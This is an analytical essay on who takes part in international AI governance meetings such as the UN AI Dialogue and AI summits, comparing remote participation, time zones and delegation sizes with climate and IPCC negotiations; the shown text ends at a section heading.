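The headcounts for Bletchley and New Delhi are not comparable. The Bletchley figure covers invited officials, executives and researchers, while the New Delhi figure of half a million comes from the Indian government and includes students and start-up staff at a public event. The number of signatories is a better measure, and it more than tripled between the two summits.

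The South Centre praises New Delhi as the first summit of the series in the Global South, and says it placed developing countries' concerns at the centre and let leaders hear diverse participants "at scale". The agenda supports part of this. The New Delhi declaration has seven themes, among them shared access to AI resources, skills, science and social inclusion. Secure and trusted AI is one of the seven, whereas the risks of the most advanced models were the main subject at Bletchley. Speakers in New Delhi called for innovators from poorer countries to be co-creators of AI instead of consumers, and the UN Secretary-General asked there for a $3 billion fund for AI capacity.

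Even so, holding the summit in New Delhi may not have given poorer countries more power. The South Centre itself describes the declaration's language as aspirational, and the outcomes are largely voluntary platforms, charters and playbooks. In New Delhi, the leading AI companies committed to share insights about how people use AI and to improve testing across languages and cultures. In Seoul, companies had promised to publish safety frameworks and to say at what level of risk they would stop. If the most serious risks would also fall on poor countries, a summit that spends less time on those risks has not obviously served these countries better.

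After the AI Dialogue in Geneva, Diana Mosquera of the Ecuadorian group Diversa wrote for the Global Network Initiative, asking how to stop participatory forums from becoming showcases that legitimise companies nobody holds to account, and how to turn representation into influence. She was not writing about New Delhi, but her questions also apply to the summit there, which had half a million visitors and voluntary company pledges. It would help to know who spoke in the main plenaries and who drafted the declaration. The South Centre lists the kinds of people who took part, from large technology companies to students, but does not count speakers by country.

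The subject had already begun to change by the Paris summit, which replaced "safety" with "action" in its title and gave more time to investment and public benefit. India co-chaired that summit, so it was shaping the agenda a year before it hosted a summit itself. Hosting probably strengthened that influence and certainly brought in more signatories, but we can't separate the effect of the city from that of the government in charge from a single summit. The 2027 summit in Geneva will provide a little more evidence. If the agenda swings back towards risk and fewer developing countries send delegations, the host will look more important than the general drift of the debate.

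### Three meetings for one fare

In July 2026 the UN held three events in Geneva in the same week: the AI Dialogue (6–7 July), the WSIS Forum (6–10 July) and AI for Good (7–10 July). ITU encouraged delegations coming for the other two to attend the AI Dialogue as well. This saves money for someone flying in from Lima, who can attend all three on one ticket and one visa.

The events overlapped, however. Counting a day at one event as one event-day, the week contained 11 event-days in five calendar days.

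| Size of team | Event-days it can cover, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| One person | 5 |
| Two people | 10 |
| Three people | 11 |

A lone delegate therefore gets three meetings for one fare but can attend less than half of them. The real share is even smaller, because each event had several sessions at once. On 7 July, when all three events were running, anyone who stayed for the end of the AI Dialogue missed the opening day of AI for Good. A large delegation can send a different person to each room and compare notes afterwards.

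The overlap has some advantages besides saving on fares. Mosquera found the richest exchanges in the side events and smaller working tables, and a crowded week has many of both. Small ministries might not have sent anyone to a two-day conference alone. If the three meetings were held separately, these ministries would probably attend only one, so combining events helps them on balance. Holding the events one after another, without overlaps, would be better still, although it would add hotel nights.

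The calendar outside Geneva was crowded too. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly six weeks of meetings, from the G7 in France in mid-June to China's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which began on 17 July. In 2027 the AI Dialogue meets in New York in early May and the AI summit in Geneva seven weeks later. Anyone who wants to attend both will need two long-haul trips. After getting through the American entry rules for the first, many will also need a second visa and a second sponsor.

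### Who stays when the delegates go home

Diplomats at a government's permanent mission, a kind of embassy to the UN, can attend meetings in the same city without paying a fare or getting a visa. They can also go to the preparatory meetings, briefings and lunches that a visiting official misses.

Attendance counts can miss local diplomats. The IGF counted 2,019 people on site at its 2017 forum in Geneva but warned that the true number might be 2,219, because diplomats with standing access to the UN buildings may never have collected a badge. The count could therefore have missed up to one in eleven participants, all from the group with the easiest access.

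Alternating between Geneva and New York shares this advantage but disrupts the work. The diplomat who followed AI in Geneva in 2026 will usually hand it over for 2027 to a colleague in New York who has a different portfolio and may never have met the people involved. Large missions can maintain continuity with a specialist in each city. A small state may have one person in New York covering all of the UN's economic work and nobody in Geneva, which makes New York a much better venue for it. Geneva is better for a small charity that has an office or long-standing contacts there.

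New York may already be the main centre of AI diplomacy. The two co-chairs of the 2026 AI Dialogue were their countries' ambassadors there, though the session was in Geneva. The governments' consultations on common understandings for 2027 will probably also depend heavily on New York missions. Estherhuysen warned in January 2025 that a new digital policy hub in New York would make participation harder for African civil society if it duplicated work in Geneva and Paris, which African civil society had only recently become able to follow consistently. Shanghai could become another centre. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries have signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base there, and few small states have technology diplomats to spare for a third city.

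The IGF spreads its preparatory work a little more widely. For its 2026 forum, it scheduled the first planning meeting in Nairobi (CADE, *IGF 2026 preparatory process begins with open consultations and MAG meeting*) and the second in Geneva (CADE, *IGF 2026 to hold second open consultations and MAG meeting*). Both were open to people online. Kenyan organisations could therefore help plan the programme in June without travelling, six months before most foreign visitors were due to arrive. The AI Dialogue could copy this cheaply by holding one of its consultations in a city such as Nairobi or Bangkok, where the UN already has large offices, while keeping the main session where the missions are.

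## What remote participation adds and loses

A person who joins a meeting from home needs no fare, visa or hotel. They do need a good connection, a tolerable hour and permission to speak, and organisers differ most over the last of these. Depending on the meeting, someone at home may be able to:

- watch a stream
- submit text before or after the meeting
- speak while the meeting is running
- take part in a decision, by accepting a text or objecting to it

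Organisers call a meeting "hybrid" whether it offers only the first of these or all four.

| Forum | Watch | Submit text | Speak | Take part in a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC plenary | Little, as sessions are closed to the public | Yes, as a reviewer of drafts | Governments did while sessions were online | Governments did while sessions were online |
| COP | Plenaries and many open events | Governments and accredited observers | Rarely | No |
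| IGF | Yes | Yes | Yes, in most sessions | Nobody negotiates a text |
| AI for Good | Much of the programme | No formal channel | In some online sessions | No |
| AI Dialogue, 2026 | Yes | Yes | In consultations and online side events | Nobody negotiated a text |

A written comment can be more useful than a spoken one. Anyone with relevant expertise can register to review an IPCC draft from home. The authors must answer every comment, and the IPCC publishes the comments and answers, so reviewers can see what happened to their suggestions. The 2021 report on the physical science of climate change received more than 78,000 comments.

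### What the first AI Dialogue offered

The United Nations listed the first AI Dialogue as in person on its registration page, the Internet Society listed it as hybrid, and the Global Donor Platform for Rural Development, a network of aid donors, listed it as virtual.

Anyone could watch the plenaries and thematic sessions on UN Web TV and send a written contribution until 30 April 2026. People at home had little chance to speak outside the side events. The Internet Society's programme lists ten side events on Zoom, and the United Nations later counted 59 side events of all kinds. According to the United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*, people had to sign up in advance to speak from the floor in the thematic sessions, and the note makes no provision for doing so remotely. A few invited speakers may still have spoken by video.

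Some of the Zoom events were held at convenient hours for the people they concerned. One on South Asia began at 11:00 in Delhi, and one led by the Latin American organisation Asuntos del Sur began at 11:00 in Lima. But the co-chairs planned to draw material for their summary from the thematic sessions, where remote participants could only listen.

Earlier consultations had been more open. In early 2025, while governments were still designing the two AI bodies, the United Nations (2025) held a virtual meeting where anyone who signed up could ask to speak for three minutes, including people with no organisation behind them. An independent researcher could therefore advise the UN on how to set up the AI Dialogue, but the Geneva meeting did not admit people without an organisation.

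### Scientific conferences before and after 2020

The best-known measurements of how meetings change when they move online come from scientific conferences. *Conference demographics and footprint changed by virtual platforms* (Skiles, Yang and colleagues, 2021) compares attendance at three conferences before and after they went online in 2020. According to Chemistry World, these were the annual meeting of the North American Membrane Society, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the meetings of the American Astronomical Society. The study also examines events designed to be online from the start, including one on photonics and one on biofilms.

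When conferences moved online, attendance by women rose by up to 253%, and attendance by students and postdoctoral researchers by up to 344%. Cost is the obvious explanation. Attending in person had cost researchers from African countries 80% to 250% of their country's yearly income per person, compared with about 3% for Americans. The difference in carbon emissions was even larger, since 7,000 online attendees had about the same footprint as one person who attended an international conference in 2019.

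The attendance figures are given as "up to" because they come from the conference with the largest change. They also measure growth in a group's numbers, which can leave its share of attendance unchanged. If 40 of 100 attendees are students and every group grows by 344%, the number of students rises to about 178, but they still make up 40% of attendees.

The AI conference ICLR was due to meet in Addis Ababa in 2020, which would have made it the first of the large machine-learning conferences held in Africa. It moved online instead, and about 5,600 people attended, roughly twice as many as had gone to New Orleans the year before. The increase shows how much easier it is to attend online than to travel, but we can't tell from it how many Africans would have gone to Ethiopia or what they would have gained from meeting the field's leading researchers there.

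The study also has no control group, so the effect of remote access is hard to separate from the lower registration fees of online conferences, the pandemic keeping people at home, and the novelty of the format. A person who watched one talk could count as much as someone who stayed for the week. Other fields saw similar growth, though. The European Geosciences Union's online meeting in May 2020 drew 26,000 people instead of the usual 16,000, according to The Energy Mix.

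About 75% of attendees at one conference and 96% at another told the researchers they still preferred to network in person, and many found the virtual sessions contrived.

In *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation*, Brucks and Levav (2022) asked pairs of people to think of new uses for a product. Pairs on a video call produced fewer ideas than pairs in the same room, and an experiment with about 1,500 engineers at a telecommunications company gave a similar result. But the pairs on video were no worse at choosing the best of their ideas. Diplomacy is very different from engineers working in pairs, but if the results carry over, delegates could choose between two draft sentences online, though they would find it harder to invent a third that both sides could accept.

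Carbon savings can conflict with equal access. The climate modeller Milan Klöwer calculated that a large American geoscience conference could cut its travel emissions by 90% if it met every two years, moved from San Francisco to Chicago, and encouraged the 36% of attendees who would travel farthest to attend online. For a meeting in Geneva, the same approach would have Fijians and Peruvians attend online while Europeans met in person.

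### When the negotiators went online

The pandemic also forced governments to try online negotiation. From 26 July to 6 August 2021, they approved an IPCC summary line by line over the internet for the first time. They approved two more this way in early 2022, over 14 and 15 days, whereas in-person sessions had usually been planned for about five. They returned to approving summaries in person in 2023.

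The online sessions produced agreed texts, and no delegate needed a visa. But a small ministry had to spare its climate specialist for two weeks instead of one, and the specialist often had to work at night. Delegates who travel to a conference abroad are at least away from the office, whereas the specialist's colleagues still expected the usual work.

The UN climate secretariat held its yearly Bonn session online from 31 May to 17 June 2021, extending it from two weeks to three and rotating the meeting hours. Governments discussed the issues but took no formal decisions. Several groups of developing countries had opposed any formal negotiation online. The chairs recorded the discussions in informal notes for the Glasgow conference later that year.

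Part of their reason was technical. To adopt a text by consensus, a chair asks for objections, waits a few seconds and brings down the gavel if nobody speaks. This treats silence as consent, but a delegate taking part online may be silent because of a power cut.

Suppose 40 delegates each have a 5% chance of being offline when the chair asks for objections, and their connections fail independently. The chance that at least one is missing is about 87%. If each has only a 1% chance of being offline, it is still about 33%. The chair can call the roll or reopen a decision, but a delegate who was cut off must ask everyone to go back over a settled point.

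In 2020 the UN General Assembly used a temporary "silence procedure" to adopt texts in writing. Its president circulated a draft and gave governments at least 72 hours to object. If none did, the text passed. Three days gives delegates time to respond even after most power cuts, but it is too slow for the last night of a negotiation, when the text may change every hour.

Delegates from small states also lost the chance to confer at the back of the room. They rely heavily on group positions, and in a hall they can check one with an ally while a rival is still speaking. A messaging group replaces some of this, but remote delegates can't see when two large delegations leave the room together.

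Bargaining probably played a part as well. Governments waiting for promises of money had reason to withhold agreement on everything else, and a poor connection was a respectable justification. The refusal left almost all the undecided questions for Glasgow, so negotiators who could not get to Scotland lost a chance to settle some of them from home.

The IPCC had an easier task than the climate negotiators. Its delegates argued over how to word a draft that scientists had already written, while the negotiators still had to agree on money and obligations. By analogy, the 2026 AI Dialogue could have let remote participants speak with little risk, because it adopted nothing. The 2027 consultations on common understandings will be closer to a negotiation, so small missions may reasonably object to settling the wording on a video call.

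### Open microphones at the IGF

The IGF lets remote participants speak in most sessions, so it is a better test of whether open access changes who takes part. In 2020 it met entirely online and counted about 6,150 participants from 173 countries. That was two-thirds more participants than in Berlin a year earlier but only 7% more countries, partly because most countries had already been represented there.

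Since then the forum has been hybrid. The IGF's totals and badge counts imply that about 2,600 people, half of all participants, joined the Addis Ababa meeting online, and about 3,000, or a third, joined the Kyoto meeting online. Its regional percentages combine online and in-person participants, so the share of each region's participants who joined online is unknown.

Participation totals suggest that remote access does not fully replace a nearby venue. African participation fell by two-thirds when the forum moved from Addis Ababa to Kyoto, even though anyone with an internet connection could join both meetings online.

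Time zones may explain some of the fall in participation. A session from 09:00 to 17:00 in Kyoto runs from 03:00 to 11:00 in Nairobi and from midnight to 08:00 in Accra. Ethiopian participation would have fallen anyway once the forum left Addis Ababa.

Attendance totals do not record who spoke. Digital Watch's *WS #214 AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* covers one session at the 2025 forum in Norway. Shikoh Gitau, who runs a Kenyan technology company, spoke as a panellist by video. The listed audience speakers were in the room, including representatives from Gambia, Ghana and Liberia. The session had an online moderator, who does not speak in the transcript. One session proves nothing about the forum as a whole, but a remote panellist can join the discussion more easily than a remote listener because the chair expects her to speak.

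### Nine to five in Geneva

The table gives local times for an eight-hour session in each of the AI Dialogue's two host cities. It also shows how many of those hours fall between 07:00 and 22:00, when a person might reasonably take part.

| Participant in | 09:00–17:00 in Geneva, July | Reasonable hours | 09:00–17:00 in New York, May | Reasonable hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suva | 19:00–03:00 | 3 | 01:00–09:00 | 2 |
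| Nairobi | 10:00–18:00 | 8 | 16:00–midnight | 6 |
| Lima | 02:00–10:00 | 3 | 08:00–16:00 | 8 |

Alternating sessions between Geneva and New York helps Lima every second year but never helps Suva. No single time would suit Suva, Lima and Nairobi, because they are spread almost evenly around the globe. A session at 19:00 UTC starts at 07:00 in Suva, 14:00 in Lima and 22:00 in Nairobi, and starting earlier or later would put it outside reasonable hours in at least one of them.

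The timetable also affects which subjects people can follow live. According to the Internet Society's listing, the 2026 sessions on AI opportunities and AI divides ran from 01:00 to 04:00 in Suva and from 08:00 to 11:00 in Lima. Those on safety and human rights ran from 19:00 to 22:00 in Suva and from 02:00 to 05:00 in Lima. A Fijian official could follow the safety session in the evening but would have had to lose a night's sleep for the session on divides, which was arguably more relevant to Fiji.

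Time zones matter little to people who can only watch, since a recording is just as good the next morning, but they become a serious barrier once remote participants may speak. Organisers who allow this without changing the timetable will mostly hear from Europe, Africa and the Middle East.

### From 1,532 submissions to four points

The best thing the AI Dialogue offered remote participants was a chance to influence its agenda. According to the United Nations (2026), the co-chairs held a first consultation in New Delhi in February 2026, during the AI summit there, and invited everyone interested to a virtual one on 18 March. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, reported that the co-chairs also confirmed people could contribute virtually and in writing.

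The March meeting was well timed, because the co-chairs issued their draft programme two weeks later, on 1 April. At the meeting, MAP-AI, the project that later sponsored a Nepali campaigner's trip to Geneva, asked for transparent procedures and dedicated routes for civil society and academics to take part. It also proposed three main themes, one of which was AI infrastructure suited to local conditions, including multilingual AI (Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI Submits Oral Inputs to the Informal Stakeholder Consultation* (2026)).

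Written submissions stayed open until 30 April, so anyone who wrote in the last four weeks was responding to themes that the co-chairs had already proposed. The four themes stayed the same apart from small changes to their titles. In the safety title, "responsible and interoperable approaches" became "interoperability and compatibility of approaches", which is closer to the wording of resolution 79/325. Governments like to reuse language they have already agreed on, and that explains this change at least as well as the submissions do.

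The thematic sessions grew from two hours each in the draft programme to three in the final one. The extra hour could reflect the letter published by Derechos Digitales, in which 32 civil society organisations asked for sessions where governments and others could respond to one another. It could also reflect the large number of ministers who wanted to speak.

The form limited respondents to four of the resolution's seven themes and 300 words to explain their choice, as a joint submission by the Centre for Communication Governance (2026) shows. If each of the 1,532 respondents used all 300 words, that one question produced about 460,000 words. Officials short of time will tend to count the ticked boxes rather than read the explanations.

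In the published results, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to ITU. More than 500 submissions, about a third of the total, asked for the process to continue after July. The General Assembly had already made the AI Dialogue annual, so its continuation is not evidence that the submissions had any influence.

A better test is to compare the ranking with the four "areas of emerging convergence" in the co-chairs' summary, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out. In short, they are:

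- AI's promise, provided that people weigh its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gain access
- divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills, which call for investment and capacity-building
- human rights throughout the life of an AI system, especially the protection of children
- international cooperation, with the UN as a place to convene it

Capacity-building, the governments' first choice, appears in two of the four points. Safety, the first choice of most other groups, has no point of its own, though risks and harm to children come up. One would expect this pattern if the summary reflected the governments in the hall more than the people who had written in.

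Other evidence points the same way. The three legal scholars at EJIL: Talk! found that the governments' statements in Geneva diverged on human rights but often returned to universal access to AI technology. A summary of "convergence" would naturally favour a subject on which most delegations agreed. The co-chairs may have read every submission carefully and still left safety out because governments disagreed about it.

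At a follow-up event on 8 July, several civil society organisations said they had had no chance to engage, and some consultations struck participants as "more monologue than dialogue", according to the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance*. Aneja and Gupta credit the co-chairs with asking how the AI Dialogue itself should work, but find it unclear how far the suggestions will be taken up.

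Even the written input looks less broad when compared with population. Asia and Africa supplied more than half of the submissions but have about 78% of the world's people. If their share of submissions was only a little over half, their representation ratio was about 0.65. Travel cannot explain that gap, so the likelier obstacles are language, lack of time and not knowing about the call. ITU also puts the number of people still offline at 2.2 billion, more than a quarter of humanity, and neither a web form nor a stream reaches them directly.

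The 32 organisations asked the UN to publish reports explaining how it had dealt with contributions. A small secretariat might not be able to answer 1,532 submissions one by one, as the IPCC does, but it could group them into perhaps 50 proposals and mark each as adopted, rejected or still disputed. The UN has put the submissions on its website, so a university team could also sort them without waiting for the secretariat.

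### Is a remote seat a second-class seat?

Botany One's account of the Skiles study includes a warning that hybrid conferences may replace impassable barriers with "second-class opportunities". Pedro de Bruyckere and Frederik Anseel, critics cited in the account, point out that virtual attendees have less chance to network (Botany One's *Virtual conferences are more inclusive. Will that disappear when in-person conferences return?* (2021)). The loss is probably greater in diplomacy, because a remote delegate may never learn of a deal offered in the corridor, while a remote scientist can still read a rival's paper.

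Limited remote participation is better than none for someone who cannot attend in person, such as a Ugandan campaigner whose visa has been refused. This is the usual defence of remote access, but it assumes that the people who join remotely would otherwise have been absent. Remote access can also lead people who would have travelled to join online instead, or give a sponsor an excuse not to pay for their travel.

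The gain from remote participation disappears if enough people who would have travelled join online instead, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 25 of 100 invitees from poorer countries would attend in person, and that a remote seat is worth a fifth of a seat in the room. If 25 of the other 75 join online, the group gains the equivalent of five in-person seats. Each traveller who switches to a remote seat reduces that gain by 0.8 of a seat, so about six switches would cancel it. If all 75 join online, the group gains the equivalent of 15 seats, and about 19 travellers would have to switch to cancel the gain.

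Remote participation could replace funded travel because it saves money. The cheapest spending plan that the IPCC's secretariat put to governments in 2026 would have moved every meeting online. A foundation that used to buy ten plane tickets may decide that ten video links are enough, and a consulate may feel more comfortable refusing a visa if the applicant can join online. The harm would fall on people from poor countries, since diplomats who live in Geneva will still attend in person.

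A chair can also improve remote participation by taking every third comment from the online queue and telling people when their turn will come, which gives them something close to equal speaking rights. Private conversation is much harder to provide remotely. In a joint report published by the Global Network Initiative after Geneva, five civil society coalitions asked for ways to contribute that would serve both people who could not attend and people who attended but never got to speak. A delegate in an overflow room has paid to travel and can talk to people during coffee breaks, but otherwise has little more access than a viewer at home.

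Moving everyone online removes the difference between attending in person and attending remotely, and for a consultation this is often the fairest choice. Participants are still unequal, because some have fibre connections and a team beside them while others have a phone and unreliable power.

### Hubs, repeated sessions and machine interpretation

A regional hub is a room where people from one region gather to join a distant meeting. It offers a reliable connection and restores some of the informal conversation of attending in person, at least among people from the same region. The IGF has used remote hubs since 2008. In 2018 the organisers of a music psychology conference linked sites in Graz, Montreal, La Plata and Sydney so that people on four continents could attend without a long flight.

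Tao, Steckel and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Trend towards virtual and hybrid conferences may be an effective climate change mitigation strategy* that well-chosen hubs could cut a conference's emissions by about two-thirds while more than half of the participants still met in person. Their model covers travel and energy use, but not whether people in a hub can influence the discussion in the main hall, which is the harder problem for a political meeting.

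Aneja and Gupta propose a version that addresses this, in which regional processes recur and have the mandate and resources to shape the AI Dialogue's priorities, with Geneva or New York as the hub. The letter that Derechos Digitales published contains a more modest request for consultations with civil society between sessions, on the margins of events such as RightsCon and the regional internet governance forums. Egriselda López, one of the 2026 co-chairs, gave language as a further reason for regional meetings. She said that Indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups had been missing from the process partly because of language barriers, and that the regional dialogues had been especially effective for this reason.

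The UN already has rooms in Nairobi, Bangkok and Santiago that could serve as regional hubs. Some Africans would still need a visa for Kenya, and Bangkok is a long flight from Suva. Organizers could also use a hub as a low-cost way to sideline people they would rather not host at the main meeting, unless hub participants have guaranteed speaking time and a rapporteur who reports to the co-chairs.

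Hours can rotate too, as they did at the 2021 climate talks. Rotation spreads the inconvenience, but people in every region still lose sleep for some sessions. For consultations, holding the same session twice works better. A session from 07:00 to 09:00 UTC falls in the evening in Suva and the morning in Nairobi, and a repeat from 13:00 to 15:00 UTC falls in the morning in Lima and the late afternoon in Nairobi. Everyone can attend once at a reasonable hour. But Fijians and Peruvians never hear each other, so somebody has to relay the arguments from the first session to the second.

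Machine interpretation could lower the language barrier at little cost, especially for languages outside the UN's official six, but the UN's transcripts of the AI Dialogue, which rely on automatic speech recognition, give reason for some caution. In the transcript of the session on AI opportunities, the name of Estonia's president, Alar Karis, appears as "Alaa Kariis", and that of Gabon's minister, Marc-Alexandre Doumba, also appears as "Dumba". Where Karis explains that data belong to citizens, the transcript reads, "We don't belong to government. We belong to citizen," though he almost certainly meant the data.

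These errors occurred in English, in a hall with good microphones. An interpreting system that works from such a transcript carries the errors into every other language, and there would probably be more of them for a speaker with a weak connection in a noisy room. The best speech systems of late 2026 may do much better than the one the UN used. Even a rough translation is far more useful to an Aymara speaker than none.

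Machine interpretation is now suitable for side events, regional consultations and first readings of submissions. Human interpreters should still handle the sessions where governments agree on exact wording for 2027, because one misheard "we" can change whose obligation a sentence describes.

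## Who speaks once inside the room

A delegate in the hall can influence the result only by getting the floor before the wording is settled. At the UN climate conferences, the chair of a plenary usually calls on coalitions first, then on individual governments, then on observers if time is left. Disputed points go to smaller informal groups, which argue over the wording and send it back. Interpreters cover the plenary in the UN's six official languages, but the informal groups normally work in English alone. A delegate from Mali can therefore give a good speech in French in the plenary and still lose the later argument over "shall" and "should" because it is held in English.

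The sociologist Danielle Falzon observed these negotiations and interviewed delegates for *The Ideal Delegation* (2021). She found that the process suits large teams that speak fluent English and include lawyers and technical specialists. Rich countries can assemble such teams far more easily than poor countries can.

### Two people and six rooms

If six informal groups meet at once in each of three two-hour slots, there are 18 meetings a day. Two delegates who split up can attend six of them, or a third. If they spend one slot a day coordinating with their coalition, they can attend four, or 22%. They also have to eat, read new drafts and report to their capital.

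The losses add up when a country cares about several points. If three points come up at unpredictable times in different rooms, and the chance of having someone present is one in three for each, the delegates will hear all three about 4% of the time and miss all three about 30% of the time. A team of 12 can put two people in every room, so that one can speak while the other talks to an ally.

The first AI Dialogue was easier to follow. According to the United Nations, it held at most two thematic discussions at a time, so a team of two could cover both, but not the side events as well.

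### Who sends large delegations

*Equity and state representations in climate negotiations* (2012), by Heike Schroeder, Maxwell Boykoff and Laura Spiers, uses official participant lists to compare the size and make-up of national delegations at the first 15 climate conferences, from 1995 to 2009. The number of delegates rose from 757, representing 170 countries, to 10,591, representing 194, so the average delegation grew from four or five people to about 55. Poorer countries generally had smaller teams and could follow less of the negotiation. The researchers recommended capping delegation size.

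Ayse Kaya and Lynne Schofield extended the series to 2015 in *Which Countries Send More Delegates to Climate Change Conferences?* (2020) and used regression to see which national characteristics go with larger delegations. Wealth and population have separate effects, with richer countries and more populous ones sending more people. A poor country with a large population can therefore still send a big delegation, while a small poor country is at a disadvantage on both counts.

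Recent lists fit the population finding better than the income finding. At the 2025 conference in Belém, the UN climate secretariat's provisional list had 789 people in China's delegation and 749 in Nigeria's. Two years earlier in Dubai, each country had registered 1,411. Nigeria is far poorer than China and has about a sixth of its population, so neither income nor population explains why their delegations were so similar in size. A likelier reason is how freely each government hands out badges. Most of Nigeria's 749 delegates in Belém were probably not negotiators, and the list does not show which ones were.

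A cap would therefore remove many guests but perhaps few negotiators. It would have to be very low to close the gap between a team of 12 specialists and a team of two.

### Size, speech and success

Schroeder and colleagues and Kaya and Schofield both measure the size of delegations, not what they achieve. Diana Panke's *Unequal Actors in Equalising Institutions* (2013) comes closer to measuring influence by studying how states negotiate in the UN General Assembly. States with more staff and money participate actively in more negotiations. Small states can still do well if they concentrate on a few subjects, which is harder when a meeting covers everything from child safety to computing power.

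Small island states are the usual example of countries that succeed in negotiations despite their size. Carola Betzold's *Borrowing Power to Influence International Negotiations* (2010) describes how their alliance used moral authority and outside expertise to shape the early climate talks, then lost influence as the talks moved on to detailed obligations. Federica Genovese, in *Weak States at Global Climate Negotiations* (2020), is more sceptical about coordination, arguing that weak states gain influence mainly when voters and leaders in strong states accept their claims as just. If she is right, public opinion in a country like Germany affects Tuvalu's influence more than a third or fourth Tuvaluan delegate would.

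Equal numbers of men and women do not guarantee equal speaking time. The UN climate secretariat timed plenary speakers at its online session in mid-2021. Men made up 51% of government delegates but used 74% of the speaking time. Women spoke for about half as long as their share of delegates would suggest, although everyone had the same video link.

This research suggests that delegation size is a better predictor of how much a country can follow and how often it speaks than of whether it gets its way. Nobody has isolated the effect of one additional delegate. Countries with large delegations also tend to have large economies, more emissions and more to offer in a bargain, so a simple comparison of winners and losers would overstate the effect of delegation size.

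### Approving an IPCC summary

The IPCC's approval of a summary for policymakers is a clear example of how spoken comments shape a text. Governments receive the draft in advance and send written comments. At the plenary, the scientists who chair the session show one sentence at a time on a screen and ask for comments. A delegate may ask for a clearer word, a different number or a deletion. The scientists who wrote the report then say whether the proposed wording still matches its chapters. If nobody objects, the chair brings down the gavel and moves to the next sentence.

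When delegates disagree, the chair may call the interested parties to the front of the room for a quick "huddle" or set up a contact group, usually with one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The group tries to bring back agreed wording. If it fails, the plenary can drop the sentence or record the disagreement. Authors can refuse a change that contradicts the science, but they cannot force governments to keep a true statement. In Berlin in 2014, governments removed charts grouping countries' emissions by income level from a summary, although the material stayed in the full report.

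This procedure favors delegates who have read the underlying chapters and can suggest a replacement sentence within a minute or two. Hannah Hughes argues in *The IPCC and the Politics of Writing Climate Change* (2024) that taking part effectively requires scientific institutions at home and officials with long experience of the process. Developed countries and a few large emerging economies have both. Many developing countries send one person, who may be new to the process and may say nothing all week.

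The Earth Negotiations Bulletin names the countries that speak, so its reports give a rough idea of who speaks most often. Its accounts of approval sessions repeatedly name countries such as Saudi Arabia, India, China, Germany, Britain and, until recently, the United States. A few small states also speak often, including Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has around 50,000 people. One well-prepared delegate can evidently do much to make up for a country's small size, but a country that depends on one such person loses that advantage when the person changes jobs.

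Counting names in the Bulletin is an imperfect way to measure influence. Its writers condense hours of talk and cannot hear everything said in a huddle. A country that speaks ten times to defend a minor point of wording may also have less effect than one that speaks once.

### Who is there at the end

Chairs tend to leave the hardest sentences until last, so delegates settle a disproportionate share of the text in the final hours. The IPCC's 2023 session in Interlaken, Switzerland, which approved the summary of its whole sixth assessment, was due to end on a Friday but ran until Sunday. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that many delegates from developing countries had left by then. Delegates who can't change their flights or pay for two more hotel nights miss the negotiations over the hardest sentences, while better-funded colleagues can stay for them.

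Delegates can also lose their say by being a few minutes late. In Dubai in December 2023, the president of the climate conference gavelled through the main decision while negotiators for the small island states were still outside, finishing their response to it. Their lead negotiator, Anne Rasmussen of Samoa, told the plenary that they had not been in the room. Delegates gave her a standing ovation, but the decision did not change. Their alliance had 39 members, so this can happen to a large coalition as well as to a lone delegate.

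### Forty-four turns at the AI Dialogue

The AI Dialogue adopted no text, so speaking there mattered less than speaking at the IPCC. But it was still the main way for a government to present its priorities to the two ambassadors who would write the summary.

There was too little time for every national delegation to speak. According to the programme published by the Internet Society, the plenary segments for governments totalled three and a half hours over two days. The United Nations allowed three minutes for individual states and five for heads of state or government, their deputies and anyone speaking for a group. Even with no pauses, only 70 three-minute speeches would have fit. On the second afternoon, 27 speakers took the floor in a 90-minute slot. At that pace, the 163 national delegations would have needed about nine hours.

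The table counts speeches from the lectern in the United Nations' transcripts. It covers the first 17 speakers on the opening day, ending with the United Arab Emirates, and all 27 on the second day. Each speech counts towards the region of the country whose representative gave it, even if it was given on behalf of a group. The European Union and the United States count with Western Europe and Others. The benchmark for the representation ratio is each region's share of UN member states.

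| UN regional group | Turns | Share of turns | Share of UN members | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 17 | 39% | 28% | 1.4 |
| Asia-Pacific | 12 | 27% | 28% | 1.0 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 7% | 12% | 0.6 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3 | 7% | 17% | 0.4 |
| Western Europe and Others | 9 | 20% | 15% | 1.4 |

By this measure, poor countries as a whole were not underrepresented. Members of the Group of 77 had 31 of the 44 turns (70%) and the least developed countries had 10 (23%), both almost exactly in line with their shares of UN membership. The gaps are regional. No Pacific or Caribbean state appears among the 44, and Latin America had only El Salvador, Chile and Uruguay, which spoke for the Group of 77. Later speakers on the first day could change these figures somewhat.

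Rank mattered more than region in deciding who spoke. Of the 44 speakers, 40 were ministers, deputy prime ministers, or heads of state or government and their deputies. Three of the other four spoke for groups, and the fourth was the American representative. More than 60 ministers came to Geneva, according to CADE, so giving them priority would have left little time for anyone else. This weakens the advantage of having diplomats in the host city, since a government that wanted to speak in the plenary apparently had to fly in a minister.

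The second day's segment ended with an apology to those who had not spoken, who probably included Finland. Finland did not speak that afternoon, and its statement is number 64 on the UN's website, where the numbers seem to follow the speakers' list (the Group of 77 spoke tenth, and its text is number 10). Finland's statement, which EJIL: Talk! quotes, calls the Dialogue an "inclusive forum". By contrast, Chile spoke twice within a few hours, once in the governmental segment and once from the floor in the closing plenary.

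The time limit applied equally to all speakers. It appears to have cut off Malawi's minister just after he introduced two young prizewinners from his country, and the American representative in the middle of an invitation to other governments.

### Companies, campaigners and more governments

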